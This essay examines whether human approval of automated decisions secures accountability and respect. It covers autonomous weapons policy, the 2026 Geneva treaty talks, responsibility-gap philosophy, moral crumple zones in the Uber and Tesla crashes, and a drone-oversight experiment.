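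Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a public statement that month. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons, and that supplying them for this use would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said that the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine were vital to the defence of democracy, and that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

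This is a safety claim, and it could stop being true if the technology improves. Someone who thought it wrong in principle for a machine to choose whom to kill would not offer to help make the machine better at it. Amodei also wrote that the weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which he said do not exist yet, but a government could meet that condition too. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, arguing that it is incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate system would presumably make the surveillance worse.

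A weapon's unreliability is a good reason to refuse it now, even if that objection may stop applying later. The objection also helps in negotiations, because a general who sees nothing wrong with autonomous killing can still accept that unreliable weapons endanger their own troops. But both sides then need a way to decide when the weapon is reliable enough. Language models have improved quickly on many tests, but those tests don't measure whether a model would recognize a wounded soldier or a school under camouflage netting. The company that sells the model and the army that wants it may also both have reasons to declare it reliable too early.

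Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented the use of Claude that Military Times describes. Claude helped rank targets within Maven, but people kept the formal authority to approve them, so a human was still in the loop. Reporters have not established what part, if any, Claude played in selecting the school. But a rule that depends on whether a person gives final approval does little to limit how much the software shapes the decision before then.

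### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on what a new agreement might contain, and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the group's draft, which combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasized the role of humans in the use of force. The experts did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding.

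States took up that question at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. But decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want.

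The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

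Her optimism has some basis, because the conference did not rule out a treaty. A News reports that the experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva can do so again in 2028.

Even a binding treaty might not cover cases like Minab. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas American commanders say people made the final decisions in Iran. To cover such strikes, states would need rules on how much information and time people have before they approve a target, and those rules would have to apply to software that only recommends targets.

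## Whether the human in the loop can answer for the outcome

Many people who want a person to approve each strike, loan or prison sentence say that somebody has to answer for it. This reason could still apply if a machine performed as well as a person, because even a machine that makes fewer mistakes will make some, and nobody can sensibly blame the machine for them. But the person who approves its decisions may be unable to answer for the mistakes either, especially if, like some weapon operators, they have no real influence over the result.

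Answering for a harm can mean explaining it, deserving blame for it or owing compensation for it, and each of these may fall to a different party. After a botched operation, the surgeon might explain what happened, the maker of a faulty instrument might deserve the blame and the hospital's insurer might pay. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, distinguish a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame, from a liability gap, where the injured person may bear the loss because nobody is liable to pay. A legislature can close a liability gap by requiring insurance, but it can't close a responsibility gap the same way, because passing a law doesn't make anyone deserve blame.

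### The responsibility-gap argument

When an ordinary machine does harm, people usually know whom to hold responsible. If a crane drops its load because the cable was too weak, the manufacturer is responsible, and if the operator overloaded the crane, the operator is. Either could have known of the danger and acted differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this no longer holds for machines that learn. Such a machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its manufacturer and operator cannot predict it, even in principle. Matthias concludes that nobody can hold them morally responsible or liable for it. Society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms that someone should answer for, even though no one meets the conditions for blame.

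The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and reached a stricter conclusion. He asked who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they don't control what it does later. The commanding officer sends it into battle but doesn't choose its targets. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

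The combined argument rests on three claims:

- Someone must be answerable when a decision does serious harm.
- A person is answerable only if they had control over what caused the harm and could have foreseen it.
- Nobody has that control and foresight over a machine that learns.

If the claims about control and about learning machines are true, nobody will be answerable for some harms. This is an objection to using the machines only if somebody must be answerable for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's argument as one about degrees, in which people bear less responsibility as they have less direct control. On that reading, there is no exact point at which a gap begins, and someone with a little control might deserve a little blame.

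A human in the loop who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one controls only whether the machine acts and can't foresee the outcome.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

People can foresee that a machine will be unpredictable without being able to predict what it will do. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Miller (2025) makes this argument about autonomous weapons. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its unpredictability could lead to many deaths, they are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result.

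Miller also points out that control comes in degrees. An army could stop a weapon from learning during a mission, give it a small warhead and a range of a few kilometres, and use it only in areas that civilians left long ago. The commander wouldn't know which vehicle it would hit, but would know a lot about the most harm it could do.

This reply works well against people who take unreasonable risks, but less well when the risk was reasonable. Suppose that 100 patients a year suffer a serious overdose at a hospital where doctors calculate the doses. The hospital tests dosing software thoroughly, monitors it closely and finds that it reduces the number to 40. Everyone involved knew that the software would harm somebody, but it would be strange to blame them for those 40 overdoses, since they chose the option that spared 60 people. They owe the patients an explanation, and the hospital should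 probably compensate them, but nobody seems to have done anything wrong. So a gap in blame can remain even when people foresaw the risk, most likely when they acted well.

Another reply is that people can share responsibility. In an example from Miller, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone video and confirm it, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. None of them kills the man alone, but each intentionally contributes to an end they all share, so they are jointly responsible for his death. This answers the worry that no one is responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it.

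Miller extends shared responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew how dangerous a weapon was. This is plausible for a company that builds weapons, but less so for one that sells the same image-recognition software to farms, shops and armies. Such a company might be negligent if it ignored an obvious misuse, but it doesn't share a goal with a particular drone crew. Sharing responsibility also can't make anyone blameworthy if everyone involved took proper care, as in the hospital case.

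Organizations can close some gaps by redesigning jobs, as Miller suggests. An army could create a post whose holder must check, before each deployment, what a weapon learned in training, and discipline a holder who skips the check. This makes someone responsible for preventing harm if the holder has the time, access and authority to do the job, but otherwise the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

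### Whether someone must always be to blame

People already live with serious harms for which nobody deserves blame. A patient may die from a rare reaction to a drug that passed every reasonable test. The family may want an explanation and money, but few people would withhold the drug just because nobody would be at fault for such a death. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, the insurer that planned to let software approve simple claims, pays for injuries without requiring proof of fault. Such a scheme closes the liability gap by compensating injured people, but the responsibility gap remains because there may still be nobody to blame.

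In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, whoever chooses between them will fail one, and may feel guilty for years despite having had no better option. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people some of that burden.

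These arguments make it hard to insist that every serious harm must have a culprit. But the comparison with a drug reaction fails when somebody benefits from the responsibility gap. A company could buy software it doesn't understand, or divide a decision among several contractors, partly to make itself harder to blame. Tolerating every gap would reward such companies. It makes more sense to tolerate a gap only when people have taken reasonable care beforehand, which means someone has to be responsible for taking that care.

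### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to explain how people could design a system so that this responsibility doesn't disappear. They call the result meaningful human control. A human in the loop isn't enough for it, because that person might only push a button by reflex when a light goes on. It also doesn't always require one, because the people in control need not be present when the system acts.

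Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On this theory, people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may not meet the first condition, because they may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed doesn't meet the second, because the reasons they act on are not really theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of how people decide and act, and then propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

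**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. For a weapon, one such reason is the presence of children near the target. The system should detect any children who are there and change what it does, without reporting children who aren't there. A record of good results isn't enough to show that it can do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that accurately classified photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The same flaw in a weapon could go unnoticed in testing and kill people when the surroundings changed.

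The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should respond to the traffic laws that legislators wrote, even when its passenger is in a hurry. Someone therefore has to decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question their definition does not settle.

**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This person's decision can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Tracing fails when no single person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use,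 while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody meant to misuse it.

Tracing helps prevent harm, since someone who understands a system and expects to answer for it can act before anything goes wrong. It also makes blame fairer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the law sometimes holds people liable for harms they merely caused, but criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government blames someone who lacked these, the blame is unfair and a prosecution may fail.

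Meeting the tracking and tracing conditions doesn't guarantee that a system does good. Suppose a commander uses an indiscriminate weapon because its indiscriminate effects bring a military advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, and the commander fully understands what is happening. Both conditions are met, and the commander is guilty of an unlawful attack. Meaningful human control in this sense is a standard for responsibility, so safety and justice need separate standards.

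### A recruiter in the loop and a shuttle without one

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a recruiter, Herbert, who makes the final decision on every application with the help of software. The software recommends rejecting an applicant, April, because it is biased against Black women, and Herbert rejects her. The software gives no reasons for its recommendation, and Herbert justifiably trusts it because it is an accredited product. Herbert is in the loop, since April would still be a candidate if he had not followed the recommendation.

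The system fails tracking because it responds to April's race and sex, which are not reasons to reject her, and would give a different answer about an equally qualified white man. It also fails tracing if the developers know that the software is unreliable for some groups but assume that employers will check its recommendations, while Herbert accepts responsibility for hiring but assumes that accreditation covers any bias. In that case, nobody both understands the software's flaws and accepts responsibility for the hiring decision. Herbert can say that he followed the recommendation, but he can't explain why April was a worse candidate, and it would be unfair to call him a racist because of a bias he had no way to see.

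A hypothetical driverless shuttle between two airport terminals illustrates the opposite case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. In this example, the airport builds a fenced track, and sensors stop the shuttle if anyone climbs the fence, a door is open or something blocks the track. A safety engineer has tested these functions. She knows that the shuttle can't reliably recognize a person in heavy rain, so she closes the line in that weather. She has the authority to do this, and knows that passengers may rightly blame her if she doesn't.

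Nobody approves the shuttle's decisions to start, brake or open its doors. It still responds to the reasons that matter on that track, partly because the fence keeps out situations it couldn't handle, and its behaviour traces back to the engineer. If a passenger breaks an arm because a component failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the engineer can explain what happened and what the airport did to prevent it. Tracing ensures that someone can answer questions about a harm, even if nobody did anything wrong.

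In these examples, the recruiter who approves every decision is less able to answer for the outcome than the engineer who approves none. But the shuttle is an easy case, because it runs on a fenced track where the airport can list nearly everything that matters. Many more situations can arise on battlefields and in hospitals. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders understood autonomous weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition.

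### When human reasons do not settle the answer

Tracking also seems to assume that the relevant reasons point to one correct decision. Kozlovski objects that they often don't. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. There may be good reasons for each, without either being better overall. The two aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. More information or computing power would not necessarily help, because there may be no best answer.

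Such choices can also affect who lives. Suppose software must recommend which of two patients should receive a donated liver. One is younger and would probably live longer with it, while the other has waited longer and has small children. The software gives the first patient a score of 71.3 and the second 70.8. To produce these scores, its designers must have decided how much waiting time is worth an extra year of life. Another hospital could reasonably choose different weights and reverse the ranking. Scores given to a decimal place make the ranking look like an objective finding, although it depends partly on the designers' choices.

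Kozlovski considers three ways in which other philosophers and engineers have tried to specify which reasons a system should track. The system could respond only to good reasons, but in the liver case the good reasons conflict. Its designers could limit it to certain situations and certain kinds of reason, but conflicts can arise within those limits. Or they could rank the reasons, so that a self-driving car, for example, lets a passenger steer unless this would endanger someone. A ranking works when one consideration clearly comes first, but it is less convincing when a commander facing a mutiny by unpaid soldiers must weigh justice, deterrence and reconciliation, which have no common unit.

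The problem affects tracing as well. A doctor could explain why the first patient was an acceptable choice, but not why the software chose that patient over the other, unless the software showed the trade-offs in its design. Kozlovski adds that when the reasons allow several options, the person using the system may see no grounds to contest its recommendation. The doctor then approves it, and no one notices that a choice was made between acceptable options.

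Tracking can survive this objection if it requires only that the system choose among the options that good reasons allow. Software that never recommends a liver of the wrong blood type, and always picks one of the patients with a strong claim, responds to reasons. But no one takes responsibility for the choice between those patients. The software could flag the case as too close to call and leave the choice to the doctor, though Kozlovski warns that it would be of limited use if this happened often. Alternatively, a health authority could publish a rule for close cases, such as giving priority to whoever has waited longer, and answer for that rule. Both solutions require a human choice, but they don't require a doctor to approve every recommendation.

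### Moral crumple zones and the death of Elaine Herzberg

Adding a person who lacks control or understanding can hide a responsibility gap without filling it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at the kind of flying the emergency required.

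In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink applies the idea to cars. Companies automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's Autopilot in Florida and died about ten seconds later when the car drove under a truck's trailer. Tesla says the driver is always responsible. Abbink argues that responsibility must be in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system, so it is unfair to blame a driver who had no time to take over.

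The public may blame the driver anyway. Abbink reports in an interview that people in simulation studies said a driver was responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. If this is common, a company can put a powerless person in the loop and expect that person to get much of the blame. The interview gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a harder case because the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had some control over the outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause.

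The investigators also found that Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency in its drivers had contributed to the crash. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing and kept reclassifying her. With the emergency braking disabled, Uber relied on the driver to stop the car. It had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention.

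An Arizona prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so the family's claim for compensation was resolved years before the question of criminal blame.

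Kozlovski argues that Uber couldn't satisfy tracing just by making the safety driver, Vasquez, responsible. It would also have had to train her and design the car so that she could realistically do the job. On this view, Vasquez deserved some blame, because she could have watched the road and knew that this was her job. But decades of research, including Bainbridge's, had shown that people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. Uber relied on her attention to prevent a death but did little to maintain it. Vasquez was a moral crumple zone at least in the sense that she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure that her employer had made more likely.

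### The "Don't blame me" experiment

People in the loop also form their own views about how responsible they are. This matters for tracing, which requires someone who understands that they may have to answer for the system. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when decision support takes away options.

In one study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos of about 40 seconds. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and the screen displayed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system had greyed out any actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with six options, others with four or two, and the rest with one. Each participant's number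 of options stayed the same throughout. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available, so narrowing the choice should have made the flights safer.

In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

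The gain in safety followed the same pattern. In the first nine rounds, people with one option made better, faster decisions than everyone else. Removing two or four of the six options did not significantly improve decisions, perhaps because participants could already recognize the worst ones. So the restriction helped only when people could do nothing but accept or reject the machine's choice. They almost always accepted it. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

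Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against leaving people with fake choices. But their last round suggests that a fake choice may be enough to make people feel responsible. No participant could have prevented the crash in that round, whether they had six options or one. Those with several options felt more responsible than those with one, though they had no more control over the outcome. They didn't know that they couldn't prevent the crash, and they had made real choices in the earlier rounds. A company could presumably produce the same feeling by adding an option that can't change the outcome.

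The experiment therefore measured how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are. The participants were members of the public with little experience of drones, and nothing real was at stake. It is also unclear whether people with one option shifted the blame to the machine. The paper's abstract reports no difference between the groups in how responsible they judged the AI to be, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Participants in all groups attributed some responsibility to the AI, which Faas and colleagues consider a mistake because most philosophers think computers can't be morally responsible for anything.

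If the same pattern held in real workplaces, some organizations might prevent more accidents by leaving people only the machine's preferred option, but those people would rightly feel less responsible for the accidents that remained. Faas and colleagues ask whether anyone should require human oversight in such a case, since the human adds little to safety and can't really take responsibility either.

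### Less harm or someone who owes redress

The philosopher Linda Eggert considers this conflict when a machine is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and in every case a driver is at fault and owes the family redress, which may include compensation, an apology and punishment. Driverless cars would kill 60, but nobody would be at fault for those deaths, so the city has to choose between less harm and more redress.

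Eggert thinks redress has value in itself, and that it is better for the duty to make amends to fall on the wrongdoer than on someone who merely has the money. If both arrangements killed 100 people, this would be a reason to prefer the human drivers. But Eggert argues that it would be perverse to accept 40 more deaths so that someone could make amends for them. Redress matters because people have a right not to be harmed, and protecting that right in the first place matters more. Eggert doesn't say exactly how much redress is worth when the difference in harm is small, and suggests it may vary from case to case.

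Driverless cars would also change who dies. Some of the 60 would have lived if people had kept driving, perhaps because a drunk driver would have crashed at a different corner from theirs. Their families might accept that the city made the right choice and still feel that it owes them something. Eggert argues that compensation doesn't depend on moral blame, so victims can be owed it even if nobody did wrong. For example, the companies that profit from the cars could pay the families, and could also owe them a full explanation. Punishment is harder to replace, since only the guilty should be punished.

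If the harm is the same with or without a human, the value of redress is still a reason to keep one, so answerability can pass the equal-performance test. But this holds only if the human would really be responsible when something went wrong. Keeping a driver who has no time to brake would give a victim's family someone to blame, but that driver would not owe them amends.

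## Whether it is disrespectful to let a machine decide to harm someone

An army may wrong someone by letting a machine decide to kill them when the machine can't understand what it is doing, even if fewer people die overall. This objection concerns the killing itself, rather than the blame, apology and compensation that come afterward. Better sensors would not answer it, so it is probably the strongest objection that remains if machines perform as well as humans.

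Critics explain the wrong in at least three ways. They say that such a killing is disrespectful, that the killer does not act for the right reasons, or that the killer lacks the capacity to understand moral choices and care about them. Whichever explanation they choose, they need to say how a robot differs from weapons that armies already use. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have found it difficult to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. Five cases help to test the explanations:

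- A sniper watches an enemy officer through a scope for several minutes and then shoots him.
- An artillery crew fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away and kills soldiers it never sees.
- A landmine kills a soldier who steps on it, months after someone buried it.
- A frightened soldier at a checkpoint shoots an attacker who runs towards him, before he has time to think.
- A driverless car can't stop in time for three pedestrians, so it swerves and kills a cyclist.

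If the laws of war allowed each killing in the first four cases, and the car could not have saved everyone, the only remaining question is whether something was wrong with how the decisions were made.

### Killing as disrespect

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they are neither moral nor mortal. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that a person should judge whether each killing is legitimate. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), tries to explain what is wrong with leaving this judgment to a machine. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him "as a subject", and he should be able to recognize that it is. Before attacking, a soldier has to consider whether the other person might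 have a right not to be attacked, for example because he is a civilian. In doing so, the soldier acknowledges the other person's humanity. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to do this.

Sparrow sees a problem with this argument. We could think of the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill people, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer and the people killed. The officer doesn't know whom the robot will kill, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away. When someone buries a landmine, it isn't even settled yet who the victim will be.

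The sniper clearly has the kind of relationship Nagel describes. The artillery crew has it only weakly, because at most they have considered what sort of people are likely to be at the coordinates. If that is enough for artillery, it should be enough for an officer who sends out a robot. Otherwise, the objection applies to much more than robots. Sparrow accepts that the comparison may make people more uneasy about landmines without making them less uneasy about robots. But the campaign against landmines was persuasive in large part because landmines kill and maim civilians, often long after a war, and that complaint would not apply to a robot that spared civilians.

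The frightened soldier gives his attacker no consideration, yet few people would accuse him of disrespect. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia 2026) offers a possible explanation, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that moral obligations arise from demands people make on each other. The soldier is capable of making and answering such demands, even if he has no time to do so at the checkpoint. He can recognize the other man as an equal and later justify what he did or feel remorse, while a machine can do none of this. This explains why the soldier differs from a robot, but it doesn't distinguish the robot from a landmine, which also lacks these abilities.

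The objection doesn't seem to apply to the car, because Nagel's principle concerns what people do to someone intentionally, and nobody meant to harm the cyclist. So a person can consistently object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity and accept driverless cars.

Sparrow's final argument is that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention, as it does with corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots with a licence to kill, and interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He concludes that states should ban these weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that an argument from convention is "(much) weaker" than critics might like.

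The weakness of this argument is that conventions change, and the survey's respondents may have been hostile for other reasons. Some may have expected robots to kill the wrong people. Even if Sparrow interprets them correctly, respect for public feeling seems a poor reason to accept many more civilian deaths. In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. If an army may send soldiers on a mission but a robot would kill fewer civilians, they think sending the robot is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

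### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had already proposed a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They doubt that anyone can reduce moral judgment to rules that a computer could follow. They also argue that even if a machine did make decisions as good as a person's, it could not make them for the right reasons.

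Purves and colleagues compare a robot that kills in war to a racist soldier who fights on the right side and kills only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates their race. A closer comparison is with a sociopath who obeys every rule but doesn't respond to moral reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but they distinguish this from a policy of deploying large numbers of them, which they think an army of robots would resemble.

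Some of our unease about the sociopath is probably fear of what he might do when nobody is watching. The equal-performance test removes that fear, and it isn't obvious how much unease is left.

The sniper may shoot the officer to help end an unjust invasion, or because he wants a medal. Armies rarely ask which, so a killing may be better when done for good reasons but still allowed without them. The artillery crew may know only that it has received an order. The frightened soldier acts from fear, and would do much the same if his fear were mistaken. If these killings are acceptable, a defender of this objection has to rely on the fact that people *can* act for the right reasons, even when they don't.

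An ordinary landmine has no reasons for killing, but it also doesn't choose its victims. Purves and colleagues imagine an improved mine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their objection applies only to the improved mine, because only that mine would choose whom to kill. Yet they think the improved mine would be morally better in one respect, since it would spare civilians.

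The car is a difficult case for them. They hope their objection does not rule out driverless cars, whose advantage lies in avoiding practical mistakes such as reacting too slowly. That defense works in ordinary traffic, but when the car swerves into the cyclist, it selects who will die, and it understands the reasons no better than a weapon does.

Purves and colleagues believe there is always a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but that it could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They therefore don't want an absolute ban. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects their argument even in principle.

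One could also reply that machines may come to appreciate reasons. Current language models can discuss moral reasons at length, and their answers often change when the morally relevant facts do. Purves and colleagues could answer that this is different from being moved by a reason. They may be right, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine is moved by reasons.

### Moral receptiveness

Eggert looks at what sort of agent makes the decision. She thinks that some choices ought to be difficult, and that a responsible agent has to be able to recognize the difficulty. She calls this ability moral receptiveness and divides it into three parts. A receptive agent can perceive moral features of a situation, such as a bystander's innocence. It can reason about how those features interact, including in situations unlike any it has met. It also wants to get the decision right and is troubled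 by the thought of getting it wrong.

Miller explains why machines may lack even the ability to perceive moral features. A computer can't detect innocence, so its programmers have to give it a physical stand-in. They might tell it to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other two-legged figures. A machine that learns from experience gets better at applying such stand-ins or finds new ones, but learns nothing about innocence. Miller also doubts that anyone will find stand-ins that work reliably in war, but that is a safety objection. If the stand-ins worked perfectly, the machine would make the same choices as someone who perceived innocence, and the main thing it would lack is an understanding of why those choices mattered.

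Moral receptiveness accounts for the frightened soldier better than acting for the right reasons does. He has the capacity even though he had no time to use it, and he may be horrified by what he did. The sniper has both the capacity and the time, so he might decide not to shoot even though he is entitled to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described declining to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because Orwell could no longer see him as just an enemy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people can make such choices because they feel mercy and compassion. A robot programmed to spare 1 in every 50 legitimate targets at random might save as many lives as merciful soldiers do, but it wouldn't be showing mercy.

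An artillery crew could feel mercy but sees nothing that would prompt it. With a landmine, only the person who buries it could feel mercy, and that person will never see the victim.

With the car, receptiveness may be more useful before the emergency than during it, because a driver has only a fraction of a second to think about who should bear the risk, while a designer has months. The designer may also have to reach a different answer from the driver. Eggert points out that individuals are usually permitted to favour their own lives to some extent, whereas a state has to treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable. It might be permissible for a driver to save himself at the cyclist's expense, yet it could be wrong for a government to let manufacturers program cars to do the same.

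Eggert thinks we owe it to each other to entrust moral judgments only to agents who are able to want to do the right thing, which is also why we wouldn't appoint psychopaths as judges. She doesn't claim that this duty always outweighs reducing harm, and she leaves open exactly when that ability matters. It presumably matters when a decision involves justice or the sacrifice of innocent people, but not when a machine sorts recycling.

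A human attacker's receptiveness may not benefit the person who dies. A soldier would probably choose to face a machine over an enemy who agonizes over each shot if the machine were half as likely to kill him. Someone who thinks it is disrespectful to let the machine decide can reply that it is wrong whatever the soldier prefers, just as it is wrong to mutilate the corpse of someone who said he wouldn't mind. But they then can't claim to be protecting the soldier's interests.

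### Agency without duties

The same lack of moral understanding makes it harder to claim that a machine's victims have been wronged. On a standard view, if I have a right not to be killed, others have a duty not to kill me, and they violate my right only if they breach that duty. A machine has no duties, a problem Eggert calls "agency without duties". Normally, we can say a commander or designer breached a duty. But if the machine acted so independently that we can't trace the death to anyone's breach, it is hard to say how the victim was wronged.

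One of three answers Eggert considers is that the victim was unlucky, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. She rejects this because an innocent person killed by an autonomous weapon had a right not to be killed, and that should have consequences, such as a claim to compensation. A death caused by a runaway trolley that the wind set in motion has no such significance.

Another answer, from the philosopher Judith Thomson, is that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would give the victim a claim, but it would also imply that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can violate rights. Jeff McMahan objects that they can't, because neither can be subject to a moral rule. To apply Thomson's view to robots but not to boulders, we would need a new category of agent that can violate duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them.

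The last answer is to build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert calls this the "moral room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. In the moral room, the rulebook produces moral decisions. Eggert objects that such a weapon, even if it never attacked a civilian, would not be complying with a duty, because it would not know it had one.

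None of these answers is fully satisfying, but the problem isn't unique to machines. Suppose the artillery crew's shell has a hidden defect that no reasonable inspection would have found, and it kills a farmer. Nobody breached a duty of care, but it still seems wrong to treat his death as if lightning had struck him. One explanation is that the army chose to expose him to a risk for its own purposes and therefore owes his family something. The same explanation would work for a robot, even one that has no duties, and for the cyclist if a city allowed driverless cars on its roads.

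Eggert raises a further problem for the view that the wrong lies in the machine's lack of a mind. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Part of the reason may be that whoever pushes him uses him as a means. If a robot can't use anyone as a means, it might be permissible for the robot to push him. Handing the act to a machine would then make a wrongful killing acceptable, which can't be right. Eggert suggests focusing on the victim's rights instead, for example with a rule that a weapon must never kill civilians. That avoids the problem, but a machine could follow such a rule as well as a person.

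### One target or a description of targets

Davidovic doubts that a person's distance from the final decision matters in itself. In her example, an operator who targets one man because of his location, uniform, weapon and direction of movement has no better moral standing than someone who tells a base defence system to fire at anyone who meets the same conditions.

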